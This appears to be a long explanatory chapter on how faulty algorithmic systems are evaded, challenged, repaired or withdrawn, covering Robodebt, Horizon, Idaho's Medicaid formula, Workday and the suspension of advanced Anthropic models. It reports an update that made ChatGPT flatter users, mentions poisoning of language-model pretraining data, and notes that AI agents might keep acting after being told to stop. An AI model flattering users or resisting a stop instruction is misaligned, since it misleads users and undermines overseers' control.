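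Weak spots in a bad system give little reason to expect that its victims can defend themselves. If a model has stopped a woman's benefits, knowing that it miscounts mugs doesn't help her unless she can find an error that works in her favour. The attackers in Go could play a vast number of practice games against a copy of the program, but a claimant can't practise on the ministry's software. Criminals who submit thousands of false claims are better placed to find its weaknesses than someone with one honest claim.

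### What disobedience can reveal

Some writers on law think the public benefits when people are able to break rules. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that technology could make enforcement nearly perfect, for example by having devices refuse to do anything the rules forbid. Perfect enforcement would also enforce the mistakes in those rules. In *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike pointed to several American states that had recently legalised marijuana or same-sex marriage. He doubted that voters could have decided to allow either if the police had caught every offender since the states were founded, because nobody would have had any experience of what they were voting on.

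A state that prevents every breach of a rule never finds out what would happen without the rule, just as the lender in the earlier example never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When some people break the rule and the predicted harm does not follow, others have evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

A platform that leaves room for couriers to swap shifts may also leave room for fraud. Bonini and Treré describe couriers in China and India who placed fake orders to improve their ranking, and restaurants that did the same with the help of couriers, who collected fees for food nobody had cooked. A courier in Naples used doctored documents to get past identity checks and ran three accounts, which other couriers regard as unfair competition. Propagandists can also plant patterns in the data that trains language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational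 Propaganda* (2026) studies how material they add to ordinary websites could end up there.

Weak enforcement also gives officials more choice about whom to punish, and they may choose unfairly. The fraud objection does not completely defeat the argument, because some evidence about a bad rule may be impossible to get while everyone obeys it, but it does limit the argument to breaches that other people can eventually see. Couples who lived together openly could change their neighbours' minds, whereas a courier with a false identity hides what he is doing, so nobody learns from it. A government can also get some of the same evidence with less fraud by trying a rule in one region first, granting exemptions or setting a date on which the rule expires. But those methods depend on officials who want to know whether the rule works, while disobedience can produce evidence even when officials don't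 want it.

### Who gains and who is left behind

The owner of a system can usually respond to resistance from outside. Bhange and colleagues cite a 2022 warning by Radiya-Dixit and others about tools that alter photographs to protect people from facial recognition. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the photograph's owner can't update the protection, but the company can wait for a model that defeats it. Artists who alter their pictures face the same difficulty, because a picture they post today has to withstand every model that anyone later trains on it.

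A company's response to a workaround may also burden people who never used it. Glovo, a Spanish delivery company, introduced facial recognition at the start of shifts to verify couriers' identities. A courier who has only used her own account now has to scan her face too, and she could lose a shift if the software fails to recognise her.

Who benefits also depends on skill and contacts. Bonini and Treré found that couriers' understanding of the apps varied with their age, education and home town. None of the couriers interviewed in Mexico was familiar with the idea of an algorithm. Couriers everywhere found some loopholes, but those who used software to book shifts automatically took shifts from colleagues who booked by hand.

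A workaround can make the system harsher for others. Chinese couriers ignore the app's suggested routes and take shortcuts, some of which break traffic laws, because they earn more by delivering faster. If a platform sets its deadlines from past delivery times, these shortcuts leave all couriers less time for later deliveries, including those who obey traffic laws.

Successful evasion also hides the fault from anyone who might repair it. Suppose a faulty rule harms 1,000 people and 2% of them would appeal, so the agency would have 20 appeals to learn from. If 900 of the 1,000 people find a way round the rule, the agency can expect only two appeals. The 100 people still caught by it are likely to be those with the fewest contacts and the least technical skill, and the problem will seem from the agency's records to have almost gone away.

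## Getting a whole system repaired or withdrawn

Evading a faulty system leaves it running, and a successful appeal usually fixes only one decision. The whole system gets repaired or withdrawn only if its owner acts or someone with authority over the owner orders it. Owners often refuse at first, and the longer they hold out, the more people the fault harms.

### How owners push back

Pi and colleagues found 87 candidate disputes in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and the news, and studied 43 of them. Three researchers sorted what each side did into categories. Pi and colleagues chose the cases for variety, and all of them had become public, so the study can't show how common each response is.

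| Owner's response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that its customers made the hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | The self-driving car company Cruise left key details out of a report to California regulators after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can object, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it is based in New York |
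| Defend the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on "poor investigative work" instead of the face match |
| Withhold information | Teachers in Houston could not at first examine the formula that rated them, because it was proprietary |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon continued a contested practice while appealing against a fine |

Courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's arguments, and the details Cruise had left out became public. Even a failed defence can give a company more time, because the people complaining have to spend months or years proving the harm. The categories don't separate true defences from false ones. Pi and colleagues accept that blaming staff is sometimes fair, and a detective who treats a face match as proof has made a mistake of his own.

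### Five factors that shape the outcome

Pi and colleagues identify five influences on whether a challenge succeeds:

- whether people can point to a definite harm and trace it to somebody
- whether they have allies and publicity
- what it would cost the owner to change, including whether an alternative is available
- whether a court or regulator can enforce a decision
- how the challengers define the problem

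Strength in one factor does not make up for the lack of another. European regulators have fined Clearview several times over well-documented harm, after complaints backed by organised campaigners. The company has no assets in the EU and has largely avoided paying, and more campaigners would not change that. People who sued Anthropic over copyright also had good evidence and allies, but in their case a US court could enforce the law against the company. They won compensation and the destruction of pirated datasets.

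Tracing the harm matters most early in a dispute, and enforcement matters most after a court victory or a promise of reform. These conclusions come from comparing a few cases, with no statistical test, but they can be compared with particular disputes, some lasting days and others decades.

### Two reversals within days

England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual's algorithm set grades partly from each school's past results. When students received their grades on the morning of Thursday 13 August, thousands learned at once that theirs were too low for their university offers. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust" and "dependable". On Monday 17 August the government gave students the grades their teachers had submitted, or the algorithm's grade where that was higher.

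The government could move this fast because schools had already sent in the teachers' grades. Scotland had also made a similar change six days earlier. Switching to those grades was easy, but it raised the share of entries graded A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for. Ofqual had designed the algorithm to prevent such a rise. A version that did this more accurately would have done little to satisfy a student marked down because of her school's record.

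On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, who soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

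OpenAI could go back to the old version because it still had it, controlled every copy of the new one and needed nobody's permission. If it had published the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it could have changed its own service but not the copies on other people's computers. Central control makes correction fast only if the company agrees that something is wrong.

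### Robodebt's private defeats

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted about four years and later led to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The government introduced it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover benefits overpaid from the 2010–11 financial year onward. Like many of Michigan's reversed fraud findings, it relied heavily on income averaging, but it averaged earnings over a whole year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this works badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

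People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's count of cases from 2016 onwards, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The tribunal therefore rejected averaging in 79% of these cases. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister whose party was in opposition at the time says that the government neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its policy.

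The department could lose individual cases without having to stop the scheme because the tribunal had power only over the debt in each case. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other claimants couldn't cite them. An appeal would have taken the question to a more public hearing and risked a ruling that applied to everyone. Whatever officials intended, accepting each loss kept the scheme going. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several inquiries by oversight agencies didn't stop it either.

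The Federal Court found the averaging unlawful in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. Compensation took longer. The broadcaster SBS reports that the royal commission advised raising benefit payments instead of creating a compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex. Claimants did better in court, where a class action settlement in 2021 included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

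### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, used no machine learning. It sometimes showed a branch as short of money when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters, who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015.

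The law of evidence made the fault harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether to change the rule.

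The presumption can mislead a court even when a system is nearly always right. Suppose 10,000 branches close their accounts each month and the software invents a shortfall in one branch in 1,000, or ten false shortfalls a month. If five subpostmasters a month really take money, two thirds of the shortfalls are false, although the software is right about 99.9% of branches. A court needs to know how often a shortfall like the one in the case comes from a bug, and it can't learn that from the system's overall reliability.

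Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes the inquiry's finding that senior and other employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Outsiders established this only after 555 claimants sued together. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, but that the version then in use was much more reliable than the earlier ones. In 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law, without individual appeals. The Post Office was still running Horizon in 2025, so it had repaired the system and kept it.

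The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, published before its main compensation scheme closed to claims in January 2026, reports payments of over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepts a recommendation to explain publicly what "full and fair" redress means. The official account of what went wrong was still incomplete in July 2026, when the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was some months from finishing the remaining five volumes of his report.

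### Idaho's Medicaid formula

Idaho sets a yearly care budget for each adult in its Medicaid programme for people with developmental disabilities. Its formula starts from a fixed sum and adjusts it for the person's circumstances. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, it called the formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the people affected. They sued in January 2012, arguing that nobody could contest a cut without knowing the reasons for it.

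The lawsuit revealed how the state had built the formula. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), officials started with 3,512 records but used only 733. Many of the discarded records contained obvious errors, including one person's budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people, but they never checked the actual number. Staff raised 62% of the individual budgets they reconsidered, and the state later abolished this reconsideration. The judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable and arbitrary to satisfy the constitutional right to due process.

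The state agreed to replace it and aimed to finish by 2019, but missed that date and then a court deadline of June 2022. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) describes two main obstacles. The state had chosen a new assessment, the SIS-A, after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three options. The publisher refused to release the SIS-A user's manual when the lawyers asked for it in 2021, a problem nobody seems to have foreseen. The court ruled that people affected by the assessment must be able to see the manual in some circumstances, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

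The state had also postponed the launch on its own. Federal officials wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, but it decided to wait instead, without seeking extra money or asking the court to move the deadline. The judge found the state in contempt for this, though he thought the contempt decision was close because the state had made serious efforts. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers' monitoring costs for one year. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

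In the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026), the state describes itself as "back to square one". It had already begun choosing another assessment and was considering three in September 2025, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. While the search continues, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. In October 2026, the department posted information about a pilot and a new report from the special master, whom the court had appointed in 2024 to help the two sides finish.

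### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

| | A-level grades | ChatGPT update | Robodebt | Horizon | Idaho formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | Students | Chatbot users | Benefit claimants | Subpostmasters | Disabled adults |
| How visibly? | All on one morning | In posts shared within days | One debt at a time | One branch at a time | One budget at a time |
| Who could be blamed? | Ofqual and ministers | OpenAI | The government | The Post Office and Fujitsu | The state |
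| What could replace it? | Teachers' grades | The previous version | Checks of actual earnings | Repaired versions | Older budgets, for now |
| Who could compel change? | Ministers | OpenAI itself | Federal Court | Courts and Parliament | Federal court |
| How long did it take? | 4 days | 3 days to start the rollback | About 4 years | About 20 years to the High Court ruling | Over 15 years so far |

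In both fast cases, the people in charge could order the change themselves and already had the replacement. Even when a workable replacement is available, the owner may not want to pay for it. Robodebt officials could have asked for payslips, but checking actual earnings takes more staff time, and the government had counted on the scheme to save money.

As in Michigan, people also found it harder to place blame when they saw only their own cases. A subpostmaster could suspect his own bookkeeping or a dishonest assistant. The tribunal and the Post Office were much better placed to notice a pattern, but neither made it public.

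The Idaho case fits the claim that one strength can't make up for the lack of another. The plaintiffs had documented harm, a clearly responsible agency and a court that ruled for them repeatedly, but they had no new formula to replace the old one. Pi and colleagues treat the delay after 2017 mainly as an enforcement problem. The contempt ruling supports that only in part, because more pressure would not have made the publisher release its manual. The plaintiffs did suggest setting each person's budget at the total cost of the services the state approved for them. The state said this might lead to waiting lists and would take as much work as introducing a new tool, and the judge agreed that it would slow things down.

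### The cost of correction delay

Correction delay is the time from a system's first wrong decisions to its repair or withdrawal. If a system makes r decisions a day and a share e of them are wrong, a delay of D days produces

r × e × D

wrong decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day with 5% wrong, 50 more people receive a wrong decision every day.

| Correction delay | Wrong decisions | Total time people spend waiting |
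|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 200 | About 1 year |
| 1 year | 18,250 | About 9,000 years |
| 4 years | 73,000 | 146,000 years |

The last column adds up everyone's wait, assuming that each person's harm continues until the owner corrects all the decisions together. People then wait half the delay on average, so with a four-year delay, 73,000 people wait an average of two years. Doubling the delay doubles both the number of people and their average wait, so the total quadruples. Someone who goes without home care for two years usually suffers much more than someone who goes without it for two days.

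Repair speed can therefore matter more than accuracy. If the owner halves the 5% error rate but still takes four years to fix the fault, 36,500 people receive wrong decisions, compared with 18,250 if the rate stays at 5% and the fix takes one year.

Delay also makes a fault more expensive to admit. If each wrong decision takes five hours to correct, one person could correct 200 of them in 1,000 hours, or about seven months. Correcting 73,000 would take about 220 people a full year, not counting any compensation. A manager who would have admitted the smaller mistake has more reason to deny the larger one, and the cost of correcting it keeps rising while he does.

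The formula doesn't fit every case. Ofqual's algorithm produced all its grades at once, so the four days of delay added no new wrong grades, although students could have lost university places because of them. A court can also stop much of the damage before a replacement is ready. In Idaho, the court restored old budgets long before anyone had a new budget formula, but this didn't protect people who joined the programme later, because they had no older budget to return to.

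A pause could have done the same for Robodebt in March 2017. Officials could have stopped issuing averaged debts while a higher court examined the question, without being certain that Carney was right. If the court had sided with them, they could have collected valid debts a few months late. They could also refund a false debt later, but they couldn't undo the distress of the person pursued for it.

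### Why victories are often partial

An owner can save money by helping only those who complain. Suppose a formula wrongly takes $5,000 from each of 1,000 people, and 20 of them sue. Repaying those 20 costs $100,000, while repaying everyone costs $5 million. If the 20 accept repayment, the lawsuit may end before a judge considers the formula. Arkansas tried something similar with back pay for the people who had challenged the home-care algorithm.

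A class action makes this harder. In Idaho, the first court order protected only the people who had sued, but the court later let 16 of them represent all roughly 3,600 participants and extended the protection to everyone. This took a lot of legal work. By 2016 the court had awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 in fees, and most of the delay in replacing the formula was still to come.

After an order is won, someone also has to check that the owner obeys it. Idaho's settlement originally made the plaintiffs' lawyers pay for ordinary monitoring, so each year of delay cost them more. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to plan for enforcement as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure. A settlement could help by making the owner pay for monitoring from the day it misses a deadline, instead of leaving the lawyers to ask a judge years later.

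People who win a dispute over a system can still lose what it was supposed to provide. In 2022, Idaho's legislature raised payments to companies that help disabled people live at home, and some lawmakers say part of the money was for services linked to the new budget tool. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that the tool never arrived and the legislature then cut the payments by $21.8 million for the following year. Supporters of the cut say rates will still be 33% higher than four years ago. The owner of one care company told lawmakers that some providers would have to close. If they do, disabled people whose budgets are protected may struggle to find a provider.

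A withdrawn system can also return in another form or another place. Google employees ended their company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract, but a few years later others were protesting against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government. Idaho planned to replace its system with another method of setting budgets that people couldn't fully examine. In a statement on the manual ruling, the ACLU of Idaho reported that 20 other states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment. People there could cite the ruling, but they would have to bring their own cases.

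Income averaging spread without any shared product. Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings made by its MiDAS system in August 2015, the same year that Australia began Robodebt. Neither country's courts could act on the other's system. An official in Canberra who searched his own department for MiDAS would have found nothing to worry about. He would have needed to ask whether anyone had tried treating irregular earnings as regular ones, and what had happened to the people accused as a result.

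## Working out whether an institution could do without the system

An owner who accepts that a system is faulty may still keep it running because the work would stop without it. The British government could drop the A-level algorithm within days because teachers' grades gave it a fallback, another way of doing the work that was ready to use.

### How the old way of working disappears

Suppose a benefits office buys software to decide claims. In the first month, the office could easily go back to deciding them by hand. A few years later it may be unable to, although nobody chose to give up that option.

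An institution often loses the staff first, since it may have bought the software to save on wages. Caputo notes that US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government has been cutting its expert workforce. An agency that has lost experts for any reason has fewer people to take over from a faulty program, though these figures don't show that AI replaced the people who left. Staff who stay get out of practice, and new recruits may never learn the old procedure.

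Meanwhile, the office stops asking claimants for information that the software doesn't use, and managers promise decisions within a day because the software can deliver them. The contract may set a minimum term or a fee for leaving. It may also leave essential documents with the supplier, much as Idaho depended on a publisher for the manual to its new assessment. Then the housing department starts using the office's decisions to set rents, so switching off the software would disrupt that department's work too. Dependence that spreads like this through a whole society could make some choices irreversible.

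An assessor can look for each of these changes. She can ask who has decided a claim by hand in the past year, read the contract's exit terms, and try to open a case file without the supplier's software. Finding out who else uses the output is harder, because the office may not know. IT departments sometimes run a "scream test", turning a service off briefly to see who complains. An office that tries this should pick a quiet hour and be ready to restart the service.

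### What a rehearsal can measure

A written contingency plan proves little until staff have tried to work from it. A rehearsal with real claims shows how long each takes to decide by hand, how many the office can decide in a day, and how many it gets wrong.

Suppose the office receives 2,000 claims a day and 40 of its staff know the manual procedure. If a claim takes half an hour and each person has seven hours, they can decide 560 a day, or 28% of the total. During an outage, the backlog is

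(daily claims − manual capacity) × days

After ten working days, 14,400 people are waiting. If the software can process 2,200 claims a day once it is running again, it clears only 200 of the backlog each day, and the office needs another 72 working days to catch up.

This fallback may still be enough for a short outage. If 500 of each day's claims come from people with no other income, the staff can decide all of those and leave the rest. But if 15% of the trained staff leave each year and the office doesn't teach the procedure to their replacements, fewer staff will know it each year.

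| Years since the office stopped teaching the procedure | Staff who know it | Claims they can decide in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 560 |
| 1 | 34 | 476 |
| 3 | About 25 | About 350 |
| 5 | About 18 | About 250 |

Within a year, the office can no longer cover even the urgent claims. An assessor should therefore ask for the date of the last rehearsal as well as its result. She should also ask who took part, because a manager who knows the date in advance can put his best people on shift.

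The fewer claims staff can decide by hand, the worse a fault has to be before anyone switches the system off. If the software wrongly refuses 5% of the 2,000 claims it handles each day, it harms 100 people a day, while switching it off would delay 1,440. A manager could reasonably leave it on, but would have little reason to if staff could decide all 2,000 by hand.

The office can keep its ability to work without the software by having staff decide a random 5% of claims by hand every day. That means 100 claims and 50 hours of work a day, or about seven people's time. It is expensive, but it also gives the office a continuous random audit of the software, as long as the staff don't see the software's answer before they decide.

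### Whether endoscopists lose their skill

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors performed without this help once they were used to it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

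Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If the drop was real and lasting, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval about 16 to 105).

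The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and they point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the later patients may still have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors' detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI arrived. A change in the patients could explain this, as could a general decline in the doctors' attention that the AI only partly made up for.

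The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, perhaps because they had an unusually good few months before the AI arrived. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with a growth of at least 5 mm.

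| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and they may have been improving anyway over the years of the trial.

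The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up AI permanently more than one whose AI fails suddenly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so there is little data on the question.

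A hospital can measure the effect on its own staff. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off and auditing performance with and without it separately. They argue that doctors who look less hard for growths may be using their attention better elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. The audit has to be large, because with only 100 colonoscopies before and 100 after, a difference of six percentage points would arise by chance about one time in three.

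### When everyone uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture can deprive a rejected job applicant of a fallback, which is to try another employer.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. There are 5,000 wrongful rejections in total whichever software the employers use, but the number of people rejected by all five depends heavily on which software they use.

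| How the five employers screen | Qualified applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|
| Each has its own model | 0.1 on average |
| Three share a model and two have their own | 10 |
| Four share a model and one has its own | 100 |
| All five share a model | 1,000 |

With separate models, the chance that all five wrongly reject the same person is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. With a shared model it is one in ten, because the model rejects the same people every time. Most applicants still do better under the shared model, which never wrongly rejects 9,000 of them. With separate models, only about 5,900 avoid wrongful rejection altogether. But the shared model wrongly rejects the other 1,000 all five times.

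The example assumes that separate models make independent mistakes, which is too optimistic if developers trained them on similar data. It also assumes that every employer hires anyone who passes, the case in which Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate algorithms give people more chances. Under these assumptions, if one employer stops using the shared model, the number of people shut out everywhere falls from 1,000 to 100. A regulator worried about monoculture might therefore achieve a lot by keeping a few independent screeners in the market, without breaking up the main supplier.

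A shared supplier also weakens the institutions' fallbacks. If the supplier withdraws the model, all its customers lose access on the same day and may compete for the same temporary staff.

### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* may show how far this theory applies to real hiring. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the plaintiff's allegation that Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. A shared model could cause that many rejections, but so could a crowded job market. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

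The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November. The plaintiffs want to represent people who say the software discriminated against them by race, sex, age or disability, a group Workday says could include millions of applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group claim in May 2025. Workday wants the judge to block the class action and reverse the May 2025 decision. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked most of these people.

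Workday still argues that its customers made the hiring decisions. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If that is right, its customers were running many different filters, and the errors would coincide less than in the example with five employers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but that number alone doesn't show how many share a model.

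The company also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens any argument based only on a long run of rejections, but it doesn't clear the software, because most job applications fail anyway. A proper test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants at both groups of employers. That test isn't possible for age with the data the plaintiffs obtained, which doesn't include applicants' ages.

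Going by the same figures, nearly 500 employers apparently handled applications with these features off, so employers could probably do without them. A court order to disable the features might therefore cause little disruption, even if replacing the rest of Workday's software would be a huge job. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

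### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most institutions never find out how much they depend on an AI system, because they never lose access to it. In June 2026, the US government forced such a loss without warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running.

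Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes what happened next. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government had let it restore Mythos 5 for a small group of American companies and agencies. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was then still arranging wider access to Mythos 5.

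Some customers could change models. StudioMeyer (2026), a small firm that was using Fable 5 that night, switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and kept working. It had stored its notes and code history outside the model, where any capable model could use them. The firm believes that most teams relying on a single model would have had to stop, but this is only its impression.

Switching may be riskier for a business that has let a model act with little supervision. The consultancy Gartner advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models, since a substitute may do worse work, use tools differently or have different safety behaviour. It suggested listing every affected process, ranking them by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model, and pausing any that couldn't tolerate a substitute. This is sensible advice, but it is late to start the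 list once the model has been withdrawn.

This was an easy test for most users. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 only on 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so few users could have dismissed staff or rebuilt their procedures around it. They also still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. We can infer little from their experience about what would happen to an institution that lost all its AI, or a model it had used for five years.

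Foreign governments had a harder time. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many US allies were already relying on Mythos for cybersecurity work. The EU obtained an offer of access after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. A second American supplier would not necessarily have been a good fallback, because the same government might be able to restrict both. That month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

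Customers still can't tell which models the government might restrict next. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it barred companies from sharing models with other governments.

### Agencies told to drop a supplier

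American federal agencies had received a broader order a few months earlier. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump told them in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models altogether. The company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the models' use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before.

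The government's dispute with Anthropic could have been a good test of whether agencies could replace a supplier, but it went to court, and agencies had less reason to finish replacing Anthropic's models while the case was pending. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes a March ruling in which Judge Rita Lin found that the law did not let the government brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

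At least one agency seems to have kept working with Anthropic. Chatham House cites reports that the company's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. If the reports are right, the agency may have been unable to do without Mythos, or may just have thought it better than the alternatives. Either way, an order to stop using a system is poor evidence that anyone has stopped, so an assessor would do better to check usage logs and invoices.

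A further directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. That may give the government more control over the suppliers it keeps, but it leaves agencies with fewer alternatives if one fails.

### Users who want to keep a system

Sometimes the institution is ready to withdraw a system, but its users object. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model seemed cold, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

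In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Some of the warmth that users missed may have been related to that fault. Complaints are an unreliable guide to whether a company should withdraw a model, because users may be attached to the behaviour that makes it harmful. But they may also have good reasons to object. Someone who has spent months working out how to get useful help from a model with their writing loses the benefit of that effort when the model is withdrawn.

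In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had given people more ways to adjust the personality of newer ones. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also probably understates how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o, because those with free accounts had been unable to choose it since August.

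The second attempt came with two weeks' notice and a closer substitute, and most users had already moved to newer models. A company can arrange all of these before it withdraws a model, unless the model's fault makes it too dangerous to leave running. In that case, the company would have to switch the model off first and deal with the protests afterwards, which is easier if it has already told users this could happen.

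## Testing whether an AI agent can be stopped

An institution with a good fallback can switch off a faulty system and keep working, provided the system stops when told to. Software that only scores claims is easy to stop, because staff can ignore the scores. An AI agent works through a task on its own and may send emails, spend money or delete files along the way. It might carry on after an instruction to stop, or act faster than anyone can follow. Some effects of its actions may remain after it stops.

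### Incidents with agents in real use

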